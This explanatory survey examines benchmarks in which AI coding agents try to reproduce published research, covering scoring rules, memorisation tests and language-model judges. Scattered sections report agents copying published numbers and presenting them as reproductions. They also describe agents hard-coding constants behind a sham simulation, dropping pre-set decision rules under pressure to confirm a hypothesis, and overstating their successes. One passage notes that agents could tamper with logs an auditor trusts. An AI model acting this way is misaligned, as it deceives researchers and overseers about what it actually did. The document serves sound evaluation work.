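With the PDF, Claude Code's overall score rose slightly, but its accuracy on the impossible tasks fell by more than a third. When the data were missing, it tended to copy the number from the paper and report it as a reproduction. This drop has little effect on the overall score because only 10 of the 221 tasks are impossible. On the other 211, its accuracy rose from about 93% to 96%, so the paper helped where a reproduction was possible. The PDF helped Codex mainly by reducing the share of papers for which it produced no answer, from 27.0% to 5.6%.

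Urging agreement seems to have made Codex worse at recognising impossible tasks, but it did not make Claude Code worse. The agents had the PDF in these runs, so the fair comparison is with the middle row. Codex fell from 90% to 60%, while Claude Code rose from 63.3% to 70.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the prompt made both agents worse, but for Claude Code they compare the result with its 100% score without the PDF. The PDF alone had lowered that score to 63.3%.

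These percentages come from only ten tasks, which each agent attempted three times, giving 30 answers. Claude Code got 19 right with the PDF and 21 with the prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. Codex's drop from 100% to 90% is three answers, which could all have come from one task.

The prompt also raised Codex's overall accuracy from 65.4% to 74.1% and cut the share of tasks it left unanswered from 12.2% to 0.5%. Pressure to find a matching result apparently made Codex keep working on code it would otherwise have abandoned. A designer who looked only at the overall score would choose this prompt, even though it makes Codex a worse auditor.

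In the immigration study, a similar prompt had a large effect on Claude Code's conclusions but little effect on its estimates. Besides the reproduction task, Alizadeh and colleagues had each agent design its own test of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did this 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt to select the results most in line with the hypothesis. Claude Code concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis in 2 of the neutral runs and 18 of the others. The average share of its estimates that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Codex concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis in 3 of the neutral runs and 5 of the others.

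Claude Code reached its new conclusions mostly by dropping its decision rule, not by loosening it. In 10 of the 20 neutral runs, it quoted in its conclusion a rule it had written before the analysis, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. With the other prompt, it did so in only 2 runs. The effect was much smaller when the prompt merely told the agent that it believed the hypothesis. Claude Code then reached 5 supportive conclusions and Codex reached 4.

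Holtdirk and colleagues found that prompts had little effect in their own reproductions. The share of effects within 0.05 of the original differed by only four percentage points between a prompt that encouraged the agent to support the claim and one that encouraged it to be sceptical. That comparison was of estimates, which also barely changed in the immigration study. Conclusions seem easier to influence, so a benchmark that asks for a verdict should set the rule for reaching it in advance and collect the estimates too.

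### Testing whether the agent remembers the paper

Hiding the results doesn't help if the model learned them in training. The usual test compares the model's performance on papers published before and after its cutoff, the date when its training data end. If the model is relying on memory, it should do worse on the newer papers.

Neither group that tried this found such a drop. Claude Code scored 93.3% on the older tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench and 96.2% on the newer ones, and Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. Kohler and colleagues found no significant difference between the older and newer papers for either agent on the ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, and grades were slightly higher for the newer ones.

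These results make it unlikely that memory accounts for most of the agents' success, but they can't rule out a smaller advantage. Only 8 of the 54 papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench appeared after Claude Code's cutoff of April 2025. If they supplied about 33 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 96% would run from roughly 85% to 99%. Tasks from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, which would widen the interval further. With five papers on each side, Kohler and colleagues could have detected only a very large difference.

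The newer papers may also have been easier, perhaps because their packages were in better order, and that would hide any help from memory on the older ones. Publication dates also don't establish whether a paper's findings were in the model's training data, because many papers circulate first as preprints, although Alizadeh and colleagues report a similar pattern when they use preprint dates. Companies also continue to train models after the main training run, and Kohler and colleagues note that their test does not cover anything learned then.

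In another test, the agent has to identify the paper from the anonymised package. Claude Code gave the exact title for 18.5% of the 54 papers, the right authors for 20.4%, and the right title, authors, journal and year for 11.1%. Codex left the authors, journal and year blank for 92.6% of papers and never got all four details right. It still completed 62.1% of the tasks, so it can't have needed to name a paper to reproduce the paper's results.

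Failing to name a paper is weak evidence that a model has never seen it, though. A model might recognise code or a data set without connecting it to an exact title, and the prompt allowed the agents to answer "NA" if they didn't know. Claude Code also gave ten correct titles, which is a fair number given that the packages were supposed to contain no clues. Comparing its accuracy on the papers it identified with its accuracy on the rest would show whether recognition was associated with better answers.

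The strongest sign of a problem is that agents score higher when they can see which paper they are reproducing. When Alizadeh and colleagues ran the social science part of CORE-Bench with titles and authors visible, Claude Code and Codex both got all 54 tasks right. With that information removed, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents had been retrieving or inferring answers from the papers' identities.

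That may be right, but the two agents failed in different ways. Most of the points Codex lost were on tasks it didn't answer, and the share of those tasks rose from zero to 16.7%. Knowing the paper might have let it answer without a working run, or the editing might have broken some of the scripts. Claude Code gave no answer on only 1.2% of tasks, so most of its new errors were wrong answers, which broken scripts are less likely to explain.

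A more direct test would give the model the claim but no data and ask for the published effect size. A close answer could come only from memory or a guess. Guessing can work fairly well, because a model that always answered *d* = 0.25 would be within 0.05 of every effect from 0.20 to 0.30, including the budget study's 0.23. The designer would therefore need to ask the same question about papers too new for the model to have seen, and compare the success rates. If the model did no better on the older papers, it probably could not recall their results on request, though it might still recognise a published number when its own code produced it.

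## Comparing reproduced numbers with published ones

An agent that works honestly from the data often gets a number close but not identical to the published one. The benchmark's designer then needs a rule for deciding whether the two agree, and researchers have no standard rule. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, collected 50 metrics from 49 large projects and 97 methodological papers, covering replications as well as reproductions. They found that each metric is used to answer a different question, and that "agreement" can mean anything from identical numbers to matching conclusions.

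The same attempt can pass under one rule and fail under another. In the invented budget study, the town's researchers published an effect of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.08. Suppose the agent overlooks the weights that make the 400 participants resemble the town's population, and gets 0.12 with a standard error of 0.07. Suppose also that a city runs the same experiment on 25,600 people and publishes an effect of 0.180 with a standard error of 0.010. For the city's experiment, the agent gets 0.158, also with a standard error of 0.010.

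| Rule | Town: 0.18 published, 0.12 reproduced | City: 0.180 published, 0.158 reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match after rounding | No | No |
| Percentage deviation | 33%, grade C | 12%, grade B |
| Within 1.96 original standard errors | Yes, 0.75 away | No, 2.2 away |
| Same sign | Yes | Yes |
| Same significance at 0.05 | No, *p* rises from 0.025 to 0.087 | Yes |
| Cohen's *d* within 0.05 | No, 0.226 and 0.172 differ by 0.054 | Yes, they differ by 0.028 |
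| Cohen's *d* within 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Same conclusion | Probably not | Yes |

### Exact matches and percentages

To test for an exact match, the scorer rounds the agent's number to as many decimals as the paper prints and checks whether it equals the published number. For example, 0.1834 matches a published 0.18. This standard suits reproduction because the same regression on the same data should give the same result. The strongest agents that Kohler and colleagues tested met it for more than 40% of the coefficients they produced.

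The rule counts all failures the same, whether the answer is 0.19 or −5. Its strictness also depends on how many digits the paper reports. If the published value is 0.02, any answer from 0.015 to 0.025 passes, which can be 25% off, but if it is 12.347, the answer must be within about 0.004%. Two nearly identical numbers can also round differently, as 0.1849 and 0.1851 do when rounded to two decimal places. Allowing a difference of one in the last published digit would keep such pairs from counting as mismatches.

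Percentage deviation gives credit for near misses. The scorer divides the difference between the two numbers by the published one, ignoring signs. Kohler and colleagues convert the result to a letter grade, with a separate rule for published values very close to zero, where percentages become unstable:

| Grade | Points | Usual rule | Published value smaller than 0.001 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
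| A | 5 | Less than 2% off | Less than 0.002 off |
| B | 4 | Less than 20% | Less than 0.02 |
| C | 3 | Less than 40% | Less than 0.05 |
| D | 2 | Less than 60% | Less than 0.1 |
| E | 1 | 60% or more, or wrong sign | 0.1 or more, or wrong sign |
| F | 0 | No number to compare | No number to compare |

Grades keep one extreme deviation from dominating an average. If an agent is off by 1%, 1% and 10,000% on three cells, its average deviation is over 3,000%, but its average grade is a B. Grades are less precise, though, because a B covers everything from 2% to 20%.

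The separate rule for tiny values creates a jump in grades. If the paper reports 0.0009 and the agent gets 0.0019, the difference of 0.001 earns an A. If the paper reports 0.0011 and the agent gets 0.0021, the same difference is 91% of the published value and earns an E. The sign rule can also be harsh. An agent that gets −0.01 where the paper reports 0.01 with a standard error of 0.05 receives an E, although both results are indistinguishable from zero.

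Percentages also suit some statistics better than others. In the town study, the agent gets a C for the coefficient, a B for the standard error and an A for the number of participants. Its p-value is about 250% too high, which is an E, even though that error follows entirely from the errors in the coefficient and standard error. P-values change so quickly with the t-statistic that a modest error in a coefficient usually causes a large percentage error in the p-value. The four grades average 3.25 points, a C.

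### Distance in standard errors

A percentage doesn't reflect how precisely the study measured the effect. Kohler and colleagues therefore also divide each coefficient's error by the standard error that the paper reported. The town's answer is off by 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75 standard errors. Their threshold of 1.96 standard errors matches the 95% confidence interval in a large sample.

This measure has no units, so a designer can combine results in dollars, years and test marks. It also shows whether an error is large compared with the study's own uncertainty. But standard errors shrink as samples grow, so the rule is much stricter for large studies. An error of 0.022 is 2.2 standard errors in the city and less than 0.3 in the town.

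The larger problem is that a confidence interval allows for sampling error, which a reproduction on the same data doesn't have. *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* (Contini, Spence and Stanley, 2024) contrasts the confidence interval with a prediction interval, which gives a plausible range for the result of a future sample. The prediction interval is wider because both results contain sampling error. If the town repeated its study with 400 new people, the difference between the two coefficients would have a standard error of 0.08 × √2 = 0.113. The 95% prediction interval would run from −0.04 to 0.40. The confidence interval, which runs from 0.02 to 0.34, would contain only about 83% of such replications. *Prediction Interval* (Spence and Stanley, 2016) proposed the wider interval for judging whether sampling error alone could explain a replication's different result.

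The published confidence interval is far too wide a tolerance for checking a reproduction. Suppose an agent's faulty code randomly discards 30 of a study's 400 participants. The coefficient would typically move by about 0.3 standard errors, so the check would almost never catch the error. If the code discarded half the participants, the coefficient would typically move by one standard error. It would still fall within 1.96 standard errors of the published value about 95% of the time, so the agent would nearly always pass.

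An agent can also pass without analysing anything if the benchmark accepts any answer within 1.96 standard errors of the published coefficient. Zero is within that range whenever the t-statistic is below 1.96 in absolute value, so an agent that always answered zero would "reproduce" nearly every insignificant result. If the paper reports 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, even −0.05 would pass, despite having the opposite sign.

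Kohler and colleagues reduce the problem by plotting the whole distribution of distances, which lets a reader apply a tighter limit. A limit of 0.1 standard errors would better test whether the agent ran the same analysis. The share within 1.96 standard errors is more useful as a measure of how often the agent's errors are small relative to the paper's own uncertainty.

### Sign, significance and conclusion

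Comparing only the signs of coefficients tests whether the agent found an effect in the published direction. Many readers care most about the direction, but an agent can easily get it right by luck. In the papers that Kohler and colleagues used, an agent that always answered "positive" would be right for 68% of the coefficients. The agents they tested scored between 75% and 91%, so the weakest did only slightly better than always answering "positive". The sign also carries very little information for coefficients near zero, since a trivial change in the analysis can reverse it.

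Replication researchers have long defined success as reaching the same conclusion about significance as the original. Heyard and colleagues cite a review of 50 psychology replications published in 2013, 44 of which used this test. The town's reproduction fails it, though it is off by only 0.75 standard errors. An agent that got 0.54 with a standard error of 0.08 would pass, although its effect is three times too large. The scorer also has to check the effect's direction, or −0.18 would pass as well.

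Comparing a reproduced result with the published one is weakest as a test when the published result was not significant, because almost any mistake that adds noise, such as dropping most of the participants from the data, makes a match more likely.

Holtdirk and colleagues ask the agent to conclude whether its analysis supports the paper's claim, supports the opposite or is inconclusive. They don't apply a threshold, so the agent can consider the size of the effect and the quality of the data, but its answer is also a matter of judgement. With a p-value of 0.087 for the town, one run might answer "inconclusive" and another might find weak support.

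Since each claim states what the paper found, the matching answer is always "support". An agent could get a perfect score by giving this answer every time without opening the data. The estimates are therefore needed to check the conclusions.

### Fixed tolerances in Cohen's d

Holtdirk and colleagues compare effect sizes by converting both results to Cohen's *d* and checking whether they differ by at most 0.05 or at most 0.20. For the town's reproduction, the difference is 0.054, just above the stricter limit. It is that small only because the agent's standard error was also too small. With the correct standard error of 0.08, the agent's *d* would have been 0.150 and the difference 0.075.

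A fixed tolerance is strict for large effects and lenient for small ones. If the published *d* is 1.5, the agent's answer has to be within about 3% of it to meet the strict limit. If the published *d* is 0.23, the broad limit allows anything from 0.03 to 0.43, which is from almost no effect to nearly twice the published one. If the published *d* is 0.15, even an answer of zero falls within the broad limit.

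The strict test can be harder to pass for large effects than for small ones, even if every paper is sound. An agent that is always 10% off would miss by 0.03 at *d* = 0.3 and pass, but miss by 0.1 at *d* = 1 and fail. Holtdirk and colleagues compared success rates for small and large published effects because large ones may partly reflect opportunistic choices by the original researchers. A lower success rate for large effects could come from those choices or from the test itself. Comparing percentage deviations across the same groups would help separate the two explanations.

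The tolerance also does not depend on sample size, which is why the town and the city swap places in the table. In a study of 400 people, the standard error of *d* is about 0.10, so the strict tolerance is half a standard error. In a study of 25,600 people, the same tolerance is four standard errors.

### Results that change every time the code runs

All of these rules require a single number to match. Some code uses random numbers, for example to set a neural network's starting weights, and gives a slightly different result each time. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval from the results. The agent's answer is correct if it falls inside the interval.

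Contini and colleagues derive this kind of interval for a laboratory that measures a substance in 100 people, finds a mean of 80 and a variance of 225, and wants to predict the mean for 200 more people. The variance of the first group's mean is 225/100 = 2.25, and that of the future group's mean is 225/200 = 1.125. The variance of the difference between the two means is the sum, 3.375, which gives a standard deviation of 1.84. The interval extends 1.98 of these standard deviations on either side of 80, from 76.35 to 83.65, where 1.98 is the critical value of *t* with 99 degrees of freedom.

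CORE-Bench has three past runs and one future run, the agent's. If *s* is the standard deviation of the three results, the interval is:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/3)

Three runs leave two degrees of freedom, for which *t* is 4.30. The interval therefore extends about five standard deviations (4.30 × 1.155 = 4.97) on each side.

Alizadeh and colleagues discarded one result from SocSci-Repro-Bench that came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38 in three runs. These values have a mean of 2.347 and a standard deviation of 0.031, so this formula would accept any answer from 2.19 to 2.50. The runs differed by less than 3%, but an agent's answer could be 6% away from their mean and still pass.

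The interval is so wide because three runs give a poor estimate of how much the results vary. With ten runs, it would extend only 2.4 standard deviations each way. The results of three runs can also be unusually close together or far apart by chance. If the results follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of three runs will usually be between 0.16 and 1.9 times the true one, so some questions will have intervals that are much too narrow and others much too wide.

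The test becomes meaningless when results vary a lot. One capsule that Siegel and colleagues rejected gave a probability of 0.42 in one run and 0.78 in the next. Three runs with that much spread would produce an interval containing every probability from 0 to 1. This is a good reason to require, as they do, that results vary little between runs.

A prediction interval also assumes that past and future results come from the same source. Contini and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for measurement or laboratory errors. For these benchmarks, the equivalent is a change in software or hardware. If an agent installs a newer version of a package that handles missing values differently, its result may fall outside an interval that describes only random variation on the designers' machines.

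Only 17 of CORE-Bench's 181 questions have answers that vary. For the other 164, the three runs gave identical results, so *s* is zero and the interval is a single point. Computers store most decimals approximately, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. An agent could therefore be marked wrong for a difference in the sixteenth decimal place. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025, lists such differences among the causes of the benchmark's grading errors.

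Nadgir and colleagues fixed this by extending each end of the interval by about one part in 100,000, the default tolerance of a standard Python function. They also accept an unrounded answer where the key contains a rounded one. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, includes a version of Siegel and colleagues' CORE-Bench that rounds the agent's answer to the precision of the key. Rounding works well when the key is 0.85, but it can't help when the key has 16 digits.

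### Missing answers and all-or-nothing scores

When designers combine the scores for individual numbers, how they treat blank answers can change the total considerably. Kohler and colleagues report sign agreement only for the coefficients an agent produced. In OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, GPT-5.4 got the sign right for 91% of these, but it produced only 86% of the required coefficients, so it got the sign right for about 78% of the full set. In another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, counting the missing coefficients lowers the same model's score from 75% to about 59%.

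A blank isn't always the agent's fault, because the data needed for a cell may be missing. Kohler and colleagues try a compromise in their appendix, counting a blank as a failure only if at least one other agent filled that cell. This removes most of the impossible cells without anyone having to identify them. But an agent's score then depends on which other agents are tested, and can fall when a new one fills more cells.

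Missing estimates affect the results less in the paper by Holtdirk and colleagues, where 11 of the 180 studies had no usable estimate. Counting these as failures lowers the share of studies within the strict tolerance from 24% to 22%, and within the broad one from 50% to 47%. However, they drop a study only if all five runs fail, so a study with one usable run counts as much as one with five.

Siegel and colleagues use the all-or-nothing rule, giving credit for a paper only if the agent answers all of its questions correctly. They also made sure that every paper has at least one question that an agent can't guess. The papers have between one and eight questions, so some are much harder to pass than others. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would pass 90% of the papers with one question and only 43% of those with eight.

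Converting averages to letters can also change a paper's grade. Kohler and colleagues average the points for the cells in each table and turn the average into a letter, with 4.5 and above an A and 3.5 to 4.5 a B. They then average the tables' letters to grade the paper. If a paper's two tables average 4.5 and 3.5 points, they get an A and a B, worth 5 and 4, so the paper averages 4.5 and gets an A. Averaging 4.5 and 3.5 directly would have given 4.0, a B.

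### Combining repeated runs

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can reproduce a paper in one run and fail in the next. Benchmark designers often run each agent several times and can report the results in at least three ways. The average success rate estimates how likely a single run is to succeed. The share of papers that the agent reproduces at least once in *k* runs, called pass@k, measures its capability. The share that it reproduces in all *k* runs, called pass^k, measures its reliability.

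Reproduced and published numbers can be far apart. At the hardest level of CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues ran their GPT-4o agent three times on 45 papers. It reproduced about 10 papers per run, 14 at least once and only 4 every time. If all the papers had been equally difficult, it would have reproduced about 23 at least once and probably none in all three runs. So the papers differed a great deal in difficulty, but the outcome for 10 of them still varied by chance from run to run.

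Pass@k is useful for finding a model's limits, but someone checking a new paper has no answer key and can't tell which run succeeded. The agent's confidence doesn't seem to help. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each task on the corrected CORE-Bench. Their average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the runs were correct, and no agent seemed better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

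Holtdirk and colleagues combine five runs into one result per study by averaging the values of *d* and taking a majority vote on the conclusion, with ties counting as "inconclusive". An occasional bad run rarely changes the vote, but it can distort the mean. If the published *d* is 0.23 and the runs give 0.22, 0.23, 0.23, 0.24 and 0.90, four runs are almost perfect, but the mean is 0.36 and the study fails the strict test. Taking the median would give 0.23. The mean can also match the published value when most runs don't. Runs of 0.03, 0.13, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.43 average exactly 0.23, although only one of them gave that value. Reporting the spread would show how much the runs disagree.

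### How much one agent's results vary

Kohler and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs by having Claude Code and Codex each reproduce 20 randomly chosen papers three times. The grades looked stable, with the best and worst runs at most one grade apart for more than 80% of the tables. Individual coefficients were much less stable. Between two runs of the same agent, the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original paper's standard error in 25% to 32% of cases.

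A large change in a few coefficients may leave a table's grade unchanged, because the grade averages many cells and each grade covers a wide range. In studies with small standard errors, even a change of a few per cent can exceed the threshold.

The variation is still striking because, as the town example showed, discarding half of a sample at random would rarely move a coefficient that far. Differences this large suggest that the agent made different choices, such as using another variable or another rule for excluding people. The comparison also leaves out any coefficient that the agent produced in only one run. However, the roughly 4,600 comparisons come from only 19 papers per agent, and coefficients from the same paper tend to change together, so the percentages could be quite different for other papers.

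So a small difference between two agents may disappear if both run again. Nadgir and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how many helper agents GPT-5.4 could run at once. With limits of 1, 3, 6 and 9, it scored 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4%. Each of the 39 tasks is worth 2.6 percentage points, so the whole range amounts to two tasks, and changing the limit may have made no difference.

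They also repeated the benchmark five times with five agents and found that the more accurate agents were more consistent. Some of this consistency follows mathematically from accuracy. An agent with a 95% chance of solving each task gets the same verdict in two runs about 90% of the time, compared with half the time for an agent with a 50% chance.

Repeating runs reduces the uncertainty caused by variation between runs, but not the uncertainty caused by the choice of papers. After three runs, Siegel and colleagues reported an accuracy of 21.5% for their best agent at the hardest level, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 percentage points either way. That interval describes how much the average would vary if the agent attempted the same 45 papers again. If it attempted a different 45 papers of the same kind, the margin would be about 12 points.

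## Scoring with rubrics and language-model judges

Comparing numbers works well when a task has one numerical answer that the agent can only get by doing the analysis, but many tasks are not like this. A machine learning paper may contain a dozen experiments, and an agent that programs ten of them correctly has done much of the work even if none of its final numbers match the paper's. An agent can also copy the published number into its script, and a program that only compares numbers will mark the answer correct.

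Agents sometimes make up results. In one physics task set by Qiu and colleagues, the agent had to simulate a quantum system. It wrote what looked like a complete simulation, but the scripts that drew the figures never used it. They plotted decay curves from formulas whose constants the agent had typed in. Several of these curves were wrong by orders of magnitude, so a numerical check would have caught them. Such a check can't catch a correct number that the agent copied. In 9 of the 400 RECLAIM attempts, the main failure was that the agent reported a number that came with the authors' files.

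### PaperBench's rubric trees

PaperBench uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. For each paper, Starace and colleagues split the job of reproducing it into a tree of requirements. The root is the whole paper, the branches are its main contributions, and the leaves are specific requirements that an attempt either meets or fails. They kept splitting until an expert who knew the paper could check any leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper.

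The agent never sees the tree. Two research engineers drafted one for each paper, and one of the paper's authors then corrected and approved it. This took several weeks per paper, and the team contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

There are three types of leaf. The judge reads different files for each:

| Type of leaf | What it checks | Main evidence | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to carry out a step correctly | Source code | 3,674 |
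| Execution | The step actually ran | Source code and the log of the run | 4,076 |
| Result match | The output agrees with a result in the paper | The log and output files, but not the source code | 566 |

Only 7% of the leaves concern the paper's results. Starace and colleagues point out that these leaves would be enough to define a successful reproduction. They added the others so that agents could earn partial credit and the benchmark could measure gradual progress.

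Every branch and leaf has a weight that reflects its importance compared with its siblings, not its difficulty. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it, and this calculation repeats up to the root. A small tree for the budget study might look like this:

| Branch and weight | Leaf and weight | Met? | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the data (1) | Code converts the trust answers to numbers (1) | Yes | 10% |
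| | Code removes duplicate respondents (1) | No | 10% |
| Estimate the effect (3) | Code fits the right regression (2) | Yes | 30% |
| | The regression runs and saves a coefficient (1) | Yes | 15% |
| | The coefficient matches 0.18 (1) | No | 15% |
| Check robustness (1) | Code fits the alternative regressions (1) | Yes | 10% |
| | Their coefficients match the paper (1) | No | 10% |

The branches score 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2, so the total is (1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5) / 5 = 65%. The agent gets this score without matching a single published number. In practice, OpenAI's o1 in one scaffold averaged 24.4% on PaperBench but 0.0% on the result-match leaves. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how many of a paper's results an agent reproduced, and reporting the three types of leaf separately is more informative.

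The duplicate respondents may also have caused the wrong coefficients. In that case, the tree penalises one mistake three times. Starace and colleagues put later steps after earlier ones, but their trees don't record which leaves depend on which.

Before grading, the agent's code is copied to a fresh machine, where a single script has to regenerate all the results. An attempt without this script gets zero on every execution and result-match leaf. The rerun prevents an agent from getting credit for output files it filled in by hand, but the code can still print a number that the agent typed in. The judge does not read the source code when it grades a result-match leaf, so such a number could pass there, although the agent would probably lose credit on the code leaves.

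### How well PaperBench's judge agrees with people

In early trials, experts took tens of hours to grade the attempts at one paper, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, instead. The model grades each leaf separately, after reading the paper, the requirement and the relevant files. If there are too many files, it first ranks them by relevance. Grading one attempt costs about $66, compared with an estimated $1,200 for 12 hours of an expert's time.

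To test the judge, the researchers took partial reproductions of five papers, graded every leaf by hand and compared the results. They measured agreement with F1, which combines two proportions. *Precision* is the share of leaves passed by the judge that the humans also passed, and *recall* is the share of leaves passed by the humans that the judge also passed. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

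The o3-mini judge's F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. Using o1 instead raised it only to 0.84 and cost more than twelve times as much. The o3-mini judge did best on result-match leaves, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst on code leaves, with 0.72. This makes sense because checking an output against a paper is easier than judging whether code is correct by reading it. The lower accuracy on code is a problem because the agents earned most of their credit on code leaves.

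The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it was wrong on about one leaf in six. Errors in both directions don't necessarily cancel out, and they can raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong ones. Suppose all requirements are equally weighted and the judge is wrong 17% of the time, whether or not a requirement is met. An attempt that met 10% of the requirements would score about 24%, because the judge would pass 83% of the requirements it met and 17% of those it failed. An attempt that met 90% would score about 76%.

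The real judge can't be this lenient with weak attempts, because four of the six models averaged 6% or less in the main test. Its error rate must depend on what it is grading. An F1 measured on five partial reproductions is good evidence that the judge is useful, but it doesn't show how accurate a particular agent's score is.

Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the rubric items about code and never runs the code. For o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so the code-only score is a poor substitute for the score on the full benchmark, which does run the code.

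### RECLAIM's auditor

In RECLAIM, the judge, which Salunkhe and colleagues call an auditor, mainly checks where the agent's number came from. The judge is Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the agents they tested. It scores each attempt from 0 to 10 using a rubric that they fixed before grading began, and a score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction.

Each agent finishes by filing a report on what it ran, what it measured and whether it thinks it reproduced the result. The auditor treats all of this as unverified. For the SharpZO paper, it would look for the command that produced the agent's accuracy on the satellite images, then check that the command used the right test images, model version and number of training images. If the logs weren't enough to verify the accuracy, the auditor could write a script to recalculate it from the agent's saved outputs. The auditor never repeats the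 experiment, so its score depends on the evidence the agent left.

The auditor records each violation with a type and a severity, and ordinary code then applies the penalties to the score. An attempt gets zero if the agent copied its number from the paper, hard-coded it, or reported a substitute measurement as if it were the target. An agent also gets no credit for reporting that some materials are missing.

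The agents' unreliable verdicts on their own work justified this suspicion. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the auditor confirmed 73 across all attempts. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

Three people then graded the 396 attempts that had started, using the same rubric and without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's judgments of which attempts were reproductions had an F1 of 0.82 against theirs. If the people had also found 73 reproductions, they and the auditor would have agreed on about 60, and each would have counted about 13 that the other rejected. The overall success rate would be the same, but the verdict on an individual paper would be less certain. For comparison, an auditor that called every attempt a reproduction would have an F1 of about 0.31.

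This check covers the attempts in the benchmark itself, which makes it more relevant to the published scores than a test on separate examples. But only one person graded each attempt, so nobody knows how often two people would have disagreed. Salunkhe and colleagues compare their 0.82 with PaperBench's 0.83, but the figures measure different things because PaperBench's judge marked single requirements, while theirs judged whole attempts.

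The auditor also relies on logs stored in a folder that the agent can write to, so the agent could have changed them. Salunkhe and colleagues have no check that would detect tampering. Keeping a second copy where the agent can't reach it would solve this with fairly little effort.

### Scoring each stage separately

A single grade does not show where an attempt went wrong. Nguyen and colleagues divided the 39 replications in ReplicatorBench into 3,128 checkpoints, which follow the work of the human teams from reading the paper to the final verdict:

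| Stage | Checkpoints | What the agent's work is compared with | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract information from the paper | 936 | Records made by human annotators | 0 to 3 |
| Find new data online | 86 | Links that the human teams used | Match or no match |
| Plan the replication | 1,170 | The human team's plan | 0 or 3 |
| Run the analysis | 390 | No reference; the judge reads the logs | 0 or 1 |
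| Interpret the results | 507 | The human team's final report | 0 to 3 |
| Give a verdict | 39 | The human team's verdict | Right or wrong |

GPT-4o grades every stage except the search for data and the final verdict. It uses a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the agent's answer matches the human reference perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues average the grades and convert the average to a 100-point scale, so grades of 3, 2 and 0 would give a score of 56.

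As a human baseline, three trained annotators extracted the same information from each paper. The judge graded each annotator's answers against those of the other two, and the average score was 71.33 out of 100. The annotators evidently chose different details or worded them differently, and the judge took marks off for this. The best agent, GPT-5, scored 63.65 on this stage, less than 8 points below the human average.

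Checkpoints can also penalise an agent for doing steps in a different order. GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on planning, partly because it left inspecting the data and translating the code until the next stage, which Nguyen and colleagues don't consider a real failure. An agent can also score well on the process and still reach the wrong conclusion. GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 95 for running the analysis but got only 77% and 67% of the verdicts right.

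PRBench has fewer categories, and most of the score depends on the numbers. A grading agent compares each attempt with an expert's own reproduction and a detailed rubric, and Qiu and colleagues combine its four scores like this:

overall = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

"Method" measures whether the agent identified the right formulas and algorithms, and "completeness" measures whether it produced all the required files. The best agent scored 78, 43, 21 and 92 on the four parts, for a total of 34. Equal weights would have given it 58.5, mainly because it was good at describing the method and producing the files. Qiu and colleagues also count complete successes, which require more than 0.9 on every part, so that high marks in one part can't hide failure in another, and no agent had any complete successes.

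PRBench uses data files as its numerical references, even where the paper shows only a graph, because models can misread axes. The tolerance for numerical error depends on the task and is wider for simulations that involve randomness. The grading agent also considers whether the results follow the expected physical pattern, so the data score still involves some judgement.

*PAPERBENCHX* has 3,168 criteria, divided into modelling, execution and validation. An agent might set up the right antenna (modelling) and complete the simulation (execution), but still fail validation because its results don't support the paper's claim. In one task on an optical component, GPT-6-Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation.

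Each attempt at these tasks must rerun from scratch, without internet access and with its earlier outputs deleted, and only the files this rerun produces count as evidence. A program checks units, file formats and numerical tolerances, while GPT-5.6-sol judges the criteria that require scientific interpretation. The agent's report can direct the judge to evidence but can't substitute for that evidence. Before admitting a task to the benchmark, experts test its rubric on successful, partly successful and invalid attempts to make sure its scores distinguish them.

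### When the answer is a verdict

In some benchmarks, the agent has to decide whether a paper holds up. A program can mark this answer, so the human judgement goes into the answer key. For REPRO-Bench, Hu and colleagues converted published human reproduction reports into four levels:

| Level | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The major findings are irreproducible | 20 |
| 2 | The code has minor errors or inconsistencies | 36 |
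| 3 | There are minor reporting problems, such as rounding | 8 |
| 4 | The major findings reproduce fully | 48 |

One level 2 paper coded missing values in its gender variable inconsistently, but this did not affect the main findings. One level 3 paper printed 3.848 as 3.9, probably because someone rounded it first to 3.85 and then to 3.9.

The lead author assigned every level, and the rest of the team, including a legal expert, checked them until everyone agreed. This should catch careless mistakes, but because the others were reviewing existing labels, it doesn't show how often people working independently would choose the same level.

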